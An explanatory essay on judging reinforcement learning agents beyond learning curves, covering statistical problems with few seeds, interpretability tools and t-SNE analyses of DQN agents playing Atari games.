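# Qualitative Analysis of What Reinforcement Learning Agents Have Learned

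## What a learning curve records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play video games and control robots, and more recently to improve language models. They mostly judge such a program by its learning curve, a plot of how much reward it collects against how long it has trained. Researchers disagree about how much weight these curves deserve. In qualitative analysis, which can replace or supplement the curves, they look at what the program represents, what it predicts and what it does in particular situations.

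### The basic terms

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number.

A state contains everything about the present that bears on what happens next. Often the agent receives only an observation, which reflects part of the state. One frame of the Atari game Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that Atari screens are observations, though a simple reading of the theory would treat them as states. The usual remedy is to give the agent the last four frames together. Changing the number of frames greatly affects how well agents play, which Castro takes as a sign that a screen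 is not a full state.

One play from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in it, often with later rewards discounted by a factor gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. For an episode of T steps with rewards R₁ to R_T:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. This discount matters in some tasks. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) describe a maze that pays 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Without a discount, an agent that took 1,000 steps to reach the goal would earn the same return as one that took 100, so it would have no incentive to hurry.

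The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function estimates the return the agent will get from a given state onwards. An action value, written Q(s, a), estimates the return when the agent starts in state s with action a. An agent can act well even when these estimates are wrong.

Agents differ in which of these they learn. A Q-network learns action values only, and acts by taking the action with the highest value. The rule behind it is Q-learning, which Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as:

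$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

After each step, the agent adds the reward r it just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. It then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that total. In a small task, the estimates can be stored in a table. DQN, the "deep Q-network" that reached superhuman scores on Atari games in 2015, uses a neural network instead.

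An actor-critic agent learns a policy and a value function together. The actor outputs action probabilities and the critic estimates values. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method of this type, also discourages large changes to the probabilities in any one round of updates. A Q-network's value estimates determine its actions, but a PPO agent's critic takes no part in choosing actions. Someone inspecting a trained PPO agent may therefore find a badly mistaken critic even though the agent plays well.

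Either type can use a recurrent network, which carries some of its activations from one step to the next. This gives the agent a memory, which helps when a single observation lacks information the agent needs.

### How researchers make a learning curve

Patterson and colleagues build a learning curve from one agent in a small maze. The agent uses Expected Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, with γ = 0.99. The only reward is 1, given at the goal, so an episode of T steps has a return of γ^(T−1). For each training step, they plot the return of the episode containing that step, so the curve looks like a staircase with one flat segment per episode.

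This agent reached the goal by chance in under 200 steps in its first episode, so its curve begins just below 0.2. The next episode took so long that the return was effectively zero. By the end, the agent reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, and the curve stayed between about 0.84 and 0.86, close to the best possible return. The curve's average height over the whole run, a common one-number summary, was 0.827.

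The horizontal axis counts steps because episodes can differ greatly in length. Suppose one agent spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode and then heads straight for the goal, while another finds the goal in 100 steps and improves more slowly from there. The first agent looks like a much faster learner when the curves are plotted against episodes, but it may have little or no lead when they are plotted against steps.

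One good run could be luck, so researchers repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the chance events it meets. They then plot the mean return across runs with a shaded band around it. In most papers the band is a confidence interval, which expresses uncertainty about the mean and shrinks towards zero as runs are added. It can instead be a tolerance interval, the range that a chosen share of the agents, say 90%, falls into. If the agents differ in performance, a tolerance interval stays wide however many are trained.

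The mean may not describe a typical agent, or any agent at all. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. The average final return was about −425. The most likely result for a single agent was about −450, and some agents managed −250. In another small test task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs went very badly. A researcher who trains ten agents there has roughly a 60% chance of seeing none of the bad ones, and with five agents the chance rises to about 77%. Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims. (The example curves in Castro's paper are means over five.)

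Some of the bad runs also fail in different ways. In Cliff World, where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode. A few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Both failures lower the mean curve, which doesn't distinguish between them.

More seeds would give a better estimate of the average score, but the score depends on choices that have little to do with the agent. Many tasks cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps. When Patterson and colleagues tried several cutoffs on Mountain Car, the same algorithm looked much better and much steadier with short cutoffs, because they limit how bad the worst episodes can get.

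On Atari, agents learn to maximise a different quantity from the score that papers plot. Castro notes that agents train on discounted rewards, while papers report the undiscounted total. DQN's designers also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings would work across games with very different scoring. An agent trained this way gets the same signal from an event worth 1 point as from one worth 1,000. Because the curve is in game points and the agent's value estimates are in discounted, clipped rewards, nobody can read the estimates off the curve, even roughly.

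### Two agents in a corridor

A toy example shows how much agents with the same learning curve can differ. A corridor has four cells in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts in the leftmost cell and can step left or right. Stepping into the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The correct action values for "right" follow by counting back from the goal. In the cell beside the goal, stepping right earns the reward at once, so the value is 1. One cell further back the reward comes a step later and the value is 0.9. The two cells before that have values of 0.81 and 0.729. One agent has learned exactly these numbers. A second agent has learned others:

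| Cell | "Right", first agent (correct) | "Right", second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Second from the goal | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third from the goal | 0.81 | 0.4 |
| Fourth from the goal (start) | 0.729 | 0.3 |

For both agents, "left" has a lower value than "right" in every cell. Both take the action with the highest value, so both walk right, reach the goal in four steps and earn a return of 0.729 in every episode. Their learning curves are the same flat line, so extra seeds and tighter error bands wouldn't help to tell them apart.

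Now we add a third action in the second cell from the goal, an exit that ends the episode with an immediate reward of 0.6. We assume that both agents value the exit correctly at 0.6 and are otherwise unchanged. The first agent still heads for the goal, because it values continuing at 0.9. The second values continuing at only 0.5, so it takes the exit, and its return drops to 0.9² × 0.6 = 0.486, while the first agent's stays at 0.729.

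The two agents would behave differently only if this exit gave a reward between 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3 both would walk past it, and at 0.95 both would correctly take it. Someone who could test only their behaviour would have to try a reward in that range to find the difference, whereas someone who could read the action values would know the range in advance.

The second agent's mistake would also disappear with a little more training. Suppose the agent keeps learning by the Q-learning rule, with α = 0.1, before the exit is added. Each trip down the corridor moves the 0.5 a tenth of the way towards 0.9, so it becomes 0.54, 0.576 and then about 0.608. After three more episodes, the agent would turn down the exit once it was added. Its learning curve stays flat throughout these episodes, so a flat curve is weak evidence that an agent has stopped learning.

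### What researchers can inspect instead

Everything a corridor agent has learned fits into eight numbers, one for each action in each cell. A network that plays Atari from the screen has no such table, so researchers have to decide what to examine. Broadly, they examine representations, the value landscape and changes in the policy.

The representation is the pattern of activations that an input produces in the network's hidden layers. If two screens look different but produce nearly the same pattern, the network is treating them as the same situation. The value landscape is the value function seen as a surface over states. In the corridor, this surface rises towards the goal, steadily for the first agent and with a sudden jump in the last cell for the second. Researchers can also follow the policy through training and record the states in which the preferred action changes, even when the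 return stays the same.

Three tools are common in this work. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as the speed of a ball, from the network's activations. A saliency map is an image marking the parts of the input to which the network's output is most sensitive. An intervention is a deliberate change to the input, activations or weights, made to see whether behaviour changes as an interpretation predicts. The corridor's exit provided a similar test, because anyone who had read the second agent's values could have predicted that it would leave early.

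Qualitative analysis examines an agent's behavior in different situations separately, whereas a learning curve, a form of quantitative evaluation, averages the agent's score over every situation it met. Despite its name, qualitative analysis often involves numbers, such as the accuracy of a probe or the values that make up a value landscape. The situations can be large or small. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, one particular sequence of interactions, or a single action.

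Some researchers instead use "qualitative" for reading a few cases by eye and "quantitative" for measuring many. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) do so in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They object that in most studies, a person looks at saliency maps for a handful of frames from one trained agent and describes the agent's strategy. This makes it easy to see what one hoped to see. Beylier, Selder and colleagues instead add up the saliency that falls on each object, such as the paddle in Pong, and average it over a fixed set of 50 inputs. They repeat this at intervals through training. Since the inputs stay the same, any change in the result must come from the network's weights.

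This makes the interpretation depend less on who is doing it, but it doesn't establish whether the agent uses what the map highlights. Beylier and colleagues accept that their averages alone can't establish this, and they also test the agents' behaviour. In Breakout, where the player knocks out a wall of bricks with a ball, they changed the colour of the bricks, among other things on the screen, and measured how well agents trained by different algorithms performed after these changes.

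## The argument about learning curves

Researchers who call for more qualitative analysis complain that learning curves are statistically weak, don't show how an agent gets its score, and are a poor guide to what will happen in new conditions. These complaints need separate answers. Training more agents, for example, makes a curve more reliable but doesn't show how any of those agents gets its score.

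In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) measured how much the field relies on scores by reviewing 144 reinforcement learning papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, excluding theoretical work. Of these, 131 (91%) included benchmarking, which means comparing the scores of two or more methods on the same tasks. Only 49 had qualitative illustrations or examples. About a third (51) had experiments meant to find out how an algorithm works, though some of these had only a single small one.

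### Too few runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found that results can depend considerably on the random seed and the scale of the rewards, and that some algorithms are more sensitive than others. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, highlighted that paper's most surprising result, which was that averaging ten runs of one algorithm in two groups of five can produce curves that look like the work of different algorithms. All the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

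Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied the problem on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 games. Papers on this benchmark usually rescaled each game's score so that random play gives 0 and an average human gives 1, averaged it over a few runs, and reported the median across the games. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game. They drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a laboratory with only a few runs might have reported. They found that the median required 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that experimenters commonly thought were enough.

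Jordan and colleagues did a similar exercise on 14 small environments, where runs take little compute. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each environment and treated the results as the true scores. Then they drew smaller samples, computed 95% confidence intervals and counted how often these missed the true scores. They concluded that nobody should trust such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm on each environment. Even at 100 seeds, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on average, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead on every environment.

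Highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds, and Jordan and colleagues estimate that using 100 would take 20 to 50 times more computing. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games, at the standard training length, take over 1,000 GPU-days. At that rate, 100 runs per game would take one GPU about 55 years. Jordan and colleagues don't expect the field to solve this problem. They advise researchers to soften their claims about which algorithm is best and to stop treating benchmark scores as sufficient evidence that an idea works.

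The choice of games also affects which agent looks better. Castro compares DQN with Rainbow, an agent that combines several later improvements to DQN, on different subsets of the Atari games, and which one comes out ahead depends on the subset. He used only five seeds, so some of this may be noise. But if Rainbow really is better at some games and DQN at others, the ranking will depend on the choice of games however many agents one trains. Papers differ widely in which games they include, often because they leave some out to save computing time.

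Castro therefore recommends looking at each game separately. A researcher would ask which games improved, whether those games share something, whether earlier papers found the same pattern, and whether the pattern holds under different settings. This is still an analysis of scores, but it may suggest where to look inside the agent.

### What a score leaves unexplained

Castro's larger complaint is that the field rewards performance over understanding. Most people who train agents on Atari want methods that are useful elsewhere, not better Atari players, so they need to know why a method works. But work that explains an agent without raising its score counts for less. And because gains on Atari are now hard to get, researchers have an incentive to move to benchmarks where gains come more easily.

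A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with a paper's main idea. Castro recalls that one team reported that its method, SimPLe, beat Rainbow on Atari 100k, but other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. He and Obando-Ceron had earlier improved DQN significantly by replacing only the optimiser, the routine that turns errors into changes to the weights. Castro also shows that a single default setting in the software can greatly change DQN's learning curve. In Atari games that give the player several lives, two common code libraries end the episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others wait until the game is over.

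Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, under the heading "Insight Beyond Learning Curves". They write that performance metrics can't show how an agent behaves to solve its task, when it makes a long-term decision and whether it sticks to it, or in what circumstances its policy will fail. They add that researchers often ignore such questions while competing for the best score. The newest work they cite is from 2022, so the argument is probably several years older than the paper's date suggests.

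One of their own experiments shows what an explanation can add. They compared several ways of feeding an agent's previous action into a recurrent network. In one design, the action is an extra input. In another, the "multiplicative" design, each action has its own set of weights for updating the network's memory. They first tested the designs in a T-shaped maze, where the agent has to remember a signal from the start that shows whether to turn up or down at the far end. All the designs had similar median scores, and a network that received no information about its actions did best.

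Schlegel and colleagues suspected that this was because nothing the agent did in the maze changed what it had to remember. They built a second version in which the agent has to turn around to look at the walls, so what it sees depends on how it has moved. In this version, the multiplicative design did best and the networks without action information failed to learn. A reader can use the explanation to guess which design will suit a third maze, whereas the scores alone show only that the ranking differs between these two.

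Jordan and colleagues call this sort of work scientific testing, which means controlled experiments meant to show how an algorithm works rather than which algorithm is best. Their example is about exploration, the problem of getting an agent to try things it hasn't tried before. They use a small grid of four rooms with two goals. One is 10 steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and the other is 17 steps away and gives a reward of 10. An agent that explores too little will settle for the nearer goal.

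They compare two remedies. The first pays the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely taken. If the agent has taken action a in state s a total of n(s, a) times, the reward it learns from is

$$\tilde{R} = R + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where R is the ordinary reward and β sets the size of the bonus. The other remedy starts episodes in states that the agent has seldom visited. Jordan and colleagues wanted to know whether these methods improve the policy everywhere or only along the routes the agent usually takes. The return from the start state can't settle this, so they also measured how far the policy's value function was from the best achievable one, over all states. Restarting in rarely visited states improved the policy over a larger part of the grid. None of the methods came close to the best value function, which surprised them and which they left as an open question.

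They also varied β. With a very large bonus (β = 5), the agent practically ignored the goals until the bonus had worn off. With a very small one, it got stuck going to the nearer goal. A benchmark of one hand-tuned setting would have shown only whether that setting worked. Each of these experiments used 100 runs, which takes little compute on a small grid. For large environments, Jordan and colleagues suggest questions that can be answered with only one run. A researcher could pause training, briefly switch the exploration method, measure the effect and restore the agent to its earlier state.

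Scientific testing only partly overlaps with qualitative analysis. A test of how sensitive an algorithm is to one of its settings, for example, may use only scores. Jordan and colleagues are also mostly interested in algorithms, whereas someone who inspects a trained agent may want to know about that agent alone. Their paper gives good reasons to run experiments other than benchmarks but less support for describing what an agent seems to be doing, and their survey counts qualitative illustrations as a separate category.

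Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that agents are hard to inspect. A recurrent agent has memory, so it has to be studied on whole sequences of events that it could really have encountered, and in a large environment many of these will never occur by chance. Many analysis tools also require a correct answer to compare the agent with. When a program is landing a spacecraft, the right action at a given moment can be extremely hard to determine, even if the physics is fully known. Schlegel and colleagues tried inspecting agents in a small task called Ring World, which the next section describes.

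### New conditions

The two agents in the previous section's corridor had the same learning curve until someone added an exit, which only one of them took. Schlegel and colleagues have such cases in mind when they ask where a policy will fail. A learning curve measures performance only in the situations that came up in training, so it is weak evidence about any others.

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position: RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, consider a different change of conditions, asking whether an algorithm that learns well in a simulator would also learn well outside one. Some researchers want to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the strongest possible Go player. They may run many copies at once, reset the game to any position and keep the best policy they find. Others use the simulator as a stand-in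 for a setting such as a water treatment plant, where the agent has to learn while running the plant. There is only one plant, nobody can reset it, and every mistake during learning has real consequences.

The same learning curve can be good for one purpose and bad for another. Vandergrift and colleagues show a curve, averaged over 20 runs, on which the agent does well for a while and then deteriorates. Someone solving a simulator can be satisfied with the policy saved from the agent's best period, but in a plant the agent would have got worse.

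Researchers plot either the return that the agent earned while learning or, more commonly, the return of a frozen copy that is tested at intervals without exploring. When Vandergrift and colleagues tried both methods with the algorithms DQN and SAC, the frozen copies gave smoother and somewhat higher curves. The gap was small in their tests, but they expect a larger one where a single exploratory action can do serious damage.

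The difference can be greater when an algorithm relies on many copies of the simulator. PQN, a recent variant of Q-learning, uses up to 1,024 copies. Vandergrift and colleagues found that it learned a simplified version of the Atari game Asterix much more slowly with one copy than with 128. Tuning raises a similar problem. Rainbow has 25 settings, and researchers normally choose such settings by trying many values and discarding the runs that went badly, but in a real plant those bad runs would affect the plant itself.

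Vandergrift and colleagues answer the objection that a paper's purpose is always clear from context with a counterexample, the Minecraft-playing agent Dreamer. Dreamer learned its own model of the game to plan with, which would be an odd choice for someone who only wanted to solve the simulator, and its creators suggested that this ability could help robots learn in the real world. Yet Dreamer trained on 64 copies of the game at once. Another objection is that researchers should use whatever gives the fastest progress and deal with the gaps later. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that later researchers would still need to know which results depended on the simulator.

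They recommend that researchers state their purpose and choose a score that matches it, such as the average return over the whole of learning. They agree that scores are often a poor guide to new conditions, but they propose choosing better scores and don't call for looking inside the agent. Martha White is an author of this paper and of the three by Jordan, Schlegel and Patterson and their respective colleagues, so the agreement among the four papers is weaker evidence of a widespread view than it might appear.

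### The case for scores

Scores are valuable because other people can compare them. A fixed set of games gives every researcher the same tasks and the same points, and makes it harder to leave out the games on which a method does badly. A written description of an agent's strategy does not protect against this kind of selective reporting.

Agarwal and colleagues corrected a misleading comparison of scores. In the published results, an algorithm called CURL appeared to be better than one called DER. But CURL's scores came from a method similar to reporting the best result reached during training, while the usual method is to average the results at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, it did far better than CURL's published figures. Researchers can therefore flatter their results with scores too, but others could copy and check the scoring method, and it is much harder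 to recheck somebody's impression of a saliency map.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and using the interquartile mean, which is the average of the runs left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. If eight runs have scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 9.2, where 1 is human level, their ordinary mean is 1.5, which is above human level even though only one run reached it. Their interquartile mean is 0.45. This average also needs fewer runs than the median to give a narrow interval.

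To show the whole spread, they recommend performance profiles. For every possible score τ, a profile gives the share of runs that did better. With K runs scoring y₁ to y_K, this is

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[y_k > \tau]$$

where the symbol 𝟙 counts 1 for each run above τ and 0 for each other run. In the example, the profile at τ = 1 is one eighth.

These tools address much of the complaint about weak statistics, but not all of it. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their intervals are too narrow with only three runs, and Jordan and colleagues found intervals of the same general type unreliable even with many more runs. Jordan and colleagues also point out that someone who needs an algorithm to work every time should care about the worst runs, which the interquartile mean leaves out. That mean could exclude all the DQN agents that learned to jump off a cliff,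 although a performance profile would still include them.

Better statistics don't solve Castro's problem with the choice of games. Castro, a co-author of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, compared DQN and Rainbow using the interquartile mean with 95% intervals, and the ranking still depended on which games he used. Better statistics also don't explain an agent's behavior or predict what it will do in untested situations, as with the two corridor agents.

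### Can an interpretation be wrong?

Another reply is that qualitative analysis is itself open to criticism. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that people who study neural networks too often make claims that no result could refute. Their examples come mostly from image and language models, but their warnings also apply to trained agents. An attractive picture can make readers feel that they understand a network even when the picture misrepresents it. A researcher who inspects examples by eye may unintentionally pick the striking ones, or may see in them what they already believed.

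They support this with cases in which the pictures misled people. Adebayo and colleagues tested several saliency methods by replacing all of a network's trained weights with random ones. Many of the maps hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. The maps still seemed sensible because people find edges meaningful. In another case, researchers found a single neuron in a language model that appeared to track whether a text was positive or negative. When others switched it off, the model could still classify sentiment almost as well.

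Leavitt and Morcos don't want researchers to give up intuition, which they regard as a necessary first step. They want them to turn it into predictions that could fail, and they show how with the example of neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Such neurons are the foundation of how the network works | "Foundation" is too vague to test |
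| Weak | If such neurons matter, we should find some | Testable, but finding them doesn't show that the network needs them |
| Average | If the network needs them, switching them off should lower its accuracy | Names an experiment and its expected result |
| Strong | Switching off curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the feature is instead spread across many neurons, removing the spread-out pattern should do more damage | Predicts the size of the effect and sets it against a rival explanation |

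Anyone can test the prediction that the second agent in the corridor will take an exit with a reward of 0.6 but not one with a reward of 0.3. That makes it much stronger than the claim that the agent "doesn't understand the goal", which would be very weak.

These points cast doubt on the idea that looking inside an agent automatically explains it better than a learning curve does, though they don't make learning curves any better at explaining it. They also make testing a condition for trusting an interpretation. The natural test is to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, so this condition suits those who worry about such situations.

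*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same demand. It finds that methods that intervene on a network's internals come closer to meeting it than heatmaps, because researchers who use them more often state hypotheses that could turn out false. But it rates most of those hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A proper test would need a part of the network that plays a stable causal role, an intervention with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. Without those criteria, a researcher who edits an agent's activations can count almost any change in its behaviour as a success.

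## Maps of hidden states in Atari and Ring World agents

The early DQN papers included pictures of what the agent had learned. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) plotted the agent's predicted value over time in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. The value jumped when an enemy appeared on the left of the screen, peaked as the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back to roughly its original level once the enemy had disappeared. An accurate value function would do the same, because it includes only future points.

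In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published a map of DQN's hidden states across many game situations. They recorded the activations in the network's last hidden layer during play, turned the activations for each screen into a point on a flat map, and coloured the points by predicted value. Points close together on such a map usually have similar activations, whether or not the screens look alike. Many researchers have since drawn similar maps, usually with the same algorithm, t-SNE.

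### How t-SNE works

Van der Maaten and Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It maps points with many coordinates to two dimensions, keeping neighbours together as far as possible. DQN's last hidden layer has 512 units, so each screen enters t-SNE as a point x with 512 coordinates.

The algorithm first converts distances into probabilities. It centres a bell curve of width σᵢ on each point i and gives every other point j a share according to how near it is:

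$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Suppose a point has only three others around it, at distances of 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 1, their probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

The user controls the width through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that each point effectively has:

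$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

If a point had k equally likely neighbours, its perplexity would be exactly k. In the example it is about 1.7, because the nearest point has most of the probability. Widening the curve to σ = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18 and raises the perplexity to 2.8. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ separately for every point until all of them have the perplexity that the user chose, often 30. It then averages the two directions, so that with n points in total, each pair has a single value:

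$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Next, the algorithm places the points on the map, usually at random, and computes similar probabilities from their map positions y. This time it uses a curve with a heavier tail, the Student t-distribution:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

Finally, it moves the points in small steps to make the two sets of probabilities agree, by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

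$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The heavy tail keeps points from crowding together in the middle of the map, but it also stretches the gaps between them. Before normalization, the bell curve with σ = 1 has a height of 0.011 at a distance of 3. The Student curve falls to that height at a distance of about 9.4, so moderately different points end up far apart.

This limits what anyone can read off the map. The distance between clusters means little, because the probability for two points in different clusters is close to zero whether the clusters are far apart or very far apart. Cluster size is also unreliable, because the algorithm uses narrow curves where points are dense and wide ones where they are sparse. Since the points start at random and the algorithm can settle into different arrangements, two runs on the same data can produce different maps.

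### Clusters in three Atari games

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, used t-SNE to map the activations of DQN agents playing Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they recorded 120,000 states and compressed each state's 512 activations to 50 numbers before drawing the map. They also wrote code to extract hand-designed features from the screen, such as the ball's position or the remaining oxygen. They worked out what the states in each cluster had in common by colouring the map according to one feature at a time and clicking on points to see the corresponding screens.

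In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball above the bricks, where it knocks out many of them with no risk of being lost. In three clusters on the map, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left side. These clusters differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered them, it stayed there until it had finished the tunnel, and the predicted value rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. The agent then always passed through the same small area of the map to reach a group of clusters where it kept the ball above the bricks. Zahavy and colleagues call this a hierarchical policy and treat tunnel digging as an "option", a small policy with its own conditions for starting and stopping.

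One of the later clusters came from a bug in the emulator that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent gave these states high values, as it did the other states after the tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network groups states by how the game works and not only by their pixels. This evidence is suggestive, but the pixels also show the ball above the bricks.

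The Seaquest map helps explain the agent's poor score of about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. A player immediately earns points for shooting an enemy, but has to collect six divers and bring them to the surface to earn points for rescuing them. The network separated states with a collected diver from states without one, but having a diver or seeing one nearby didn't raise the predicted value, which mostly followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies. The agent never collected more than two divers and never explored the bottom of the sea. A low learning curve alone couldn't show whether the network failed to detect the divers or detected them without predicting more reward for collecting them.

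In Pacman, the agent collected the four bonus bricks in the corners of the maze in a fixed order. It gave lower values to states in which a box worth 100 points was on the screen. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping, which makes those 100 points count as only 1. They also found a possible fault in how DQN starts an episode, when the agent needs several frames but has only one and the program fills the gap with blank frames. On the maps, these opening states lay in isolated areas and had wrong values. They suggest repeating the first frame instead, but they didn't test this.

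Zahavy and colleagues conclude that this grouping of states explains DQN's success. Their results make that doubtful, because the Seaquest agent played far worse than experts even though it also had clear clusters and an option for refuelling with oxygen. The clusters may be necessary for playing well, but they are not enough. They also don't compare the maps with those of an untrained network, which could group similar screens together without having learned anything.

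### From a map to a simpler model of the game

Reading a map by hand is slow and takes experience, so Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016) automated it for Breakout and Pacman in *Visualizing Dynamics*. In an extended version of *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) developed the idea into a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP), a simplified game in which each state is a cluster and each action is a "skill" that takes the agent from one cluster to another.

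They start from a standard clustering method, K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K cluster centres μ. Because this ignores the order of events, they changed it to consider the w states before and after each state as well:

$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{s=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_s - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

A state then joins a cluster only if the states around it in time are also close to that cluster's centre. From the recorded play, they count how often the agent goes from cluster i to cluster j, which gives a transition probability P_ij, and average the time and reward that each move takes. They build many such models, with 15 to 25 clusters, and choose among them by several criteria. One is entropy:

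$$e = -\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

where |C_i| is the number of states in cluster i. A cluster that always leads to the same next cluster adds nothing to e, while one that leads to many adds a lot. A low e therefore means that the clusters follow one another predictably.

The automatic method recovered most of the clusters that the researchers had found by hand, including the tunnel. The chosen models did better than 10,000 models with random clusters on every criterion, though this is a weak test. The values calculated from the simplified game were also close to DQN's own. But the clustering used only each state's two t-SNE coordinates and its predicted value. Any distortion in the t-SNE map therefore carries over to the model, and some of the agreement in values is expected because the clustering groups states with similar values.

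Zahavy and colleagues also tested whether they could use the model to predict when an agent was about to do badly. They built it from 100 episodes and estimated separate transition probabilities for the best and worst of them. They then followed 60 new episodes and "ejected" the agent once its moves looked more like those in the bad episodes. The episodes without an ejection had an average reward 36% higher than the full set in Breakout, 20% higher in Seaquest and 4.7% higher in Pacman. This is evidence that the clusters contain information about what will happen next, though the averages rose because episodes were left out, not because the agent played better. They report no comparison with a simpler alarm, such as a drop in the predicted value, which might have worked as well.

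### Comparing agents trained by different algorithms

All of these maps come from DQN agents. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, released a collection of agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 Atari games, with at least three runs of each. The collection includes DQN and two of its descendants, Rainbow and Ape-X, and two methods that adjust the policy directly, A2C and IMPALA. The other two, ES and a genetic algorithm, are evolutionary methods, which make random changes to a network's weights and favour the changes that score well.

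Such and colleagues compared agents by mapping the contents of the game console's memory, 1,024 bits that record the true state of the game and have the same meaning for every agent. A map of hidden activations isn't suitable for this comparison because each training run produces its own representation, so unit 40 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 40 in another. In Seaquest, A2C and ES visited largely the same part of the memory map, while Ape-X visited a different part. Videos of the agents are consistent with this, as A2C, ES and the genetic algorithm all settled on the same poor strategy.

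They also trained an image classifier to predict from a single frame which algorithm was playing. In Seaquest it often confused these same three algorithms, although in most games it could tell all seven apart quite well. Both results concern the situations that agents get into, not how the agents represent those situations.

Such and colleagues had to examine the networks' representations one network at a time. They found a unit in an Ape-X agent that responded to submarines, and confirmed this by collecting the image patches that activated it most. They found no such unit in the evolutionary agents. The networks trained by A2C, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X also had larger first-layer weights for the current frame than for the three earlier ones, while the evolutionary networks did not. Such and colleagues present these as first explorations, and the claim about the submarine unit is based on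 very few agents.

### Ring World, where the true state is known

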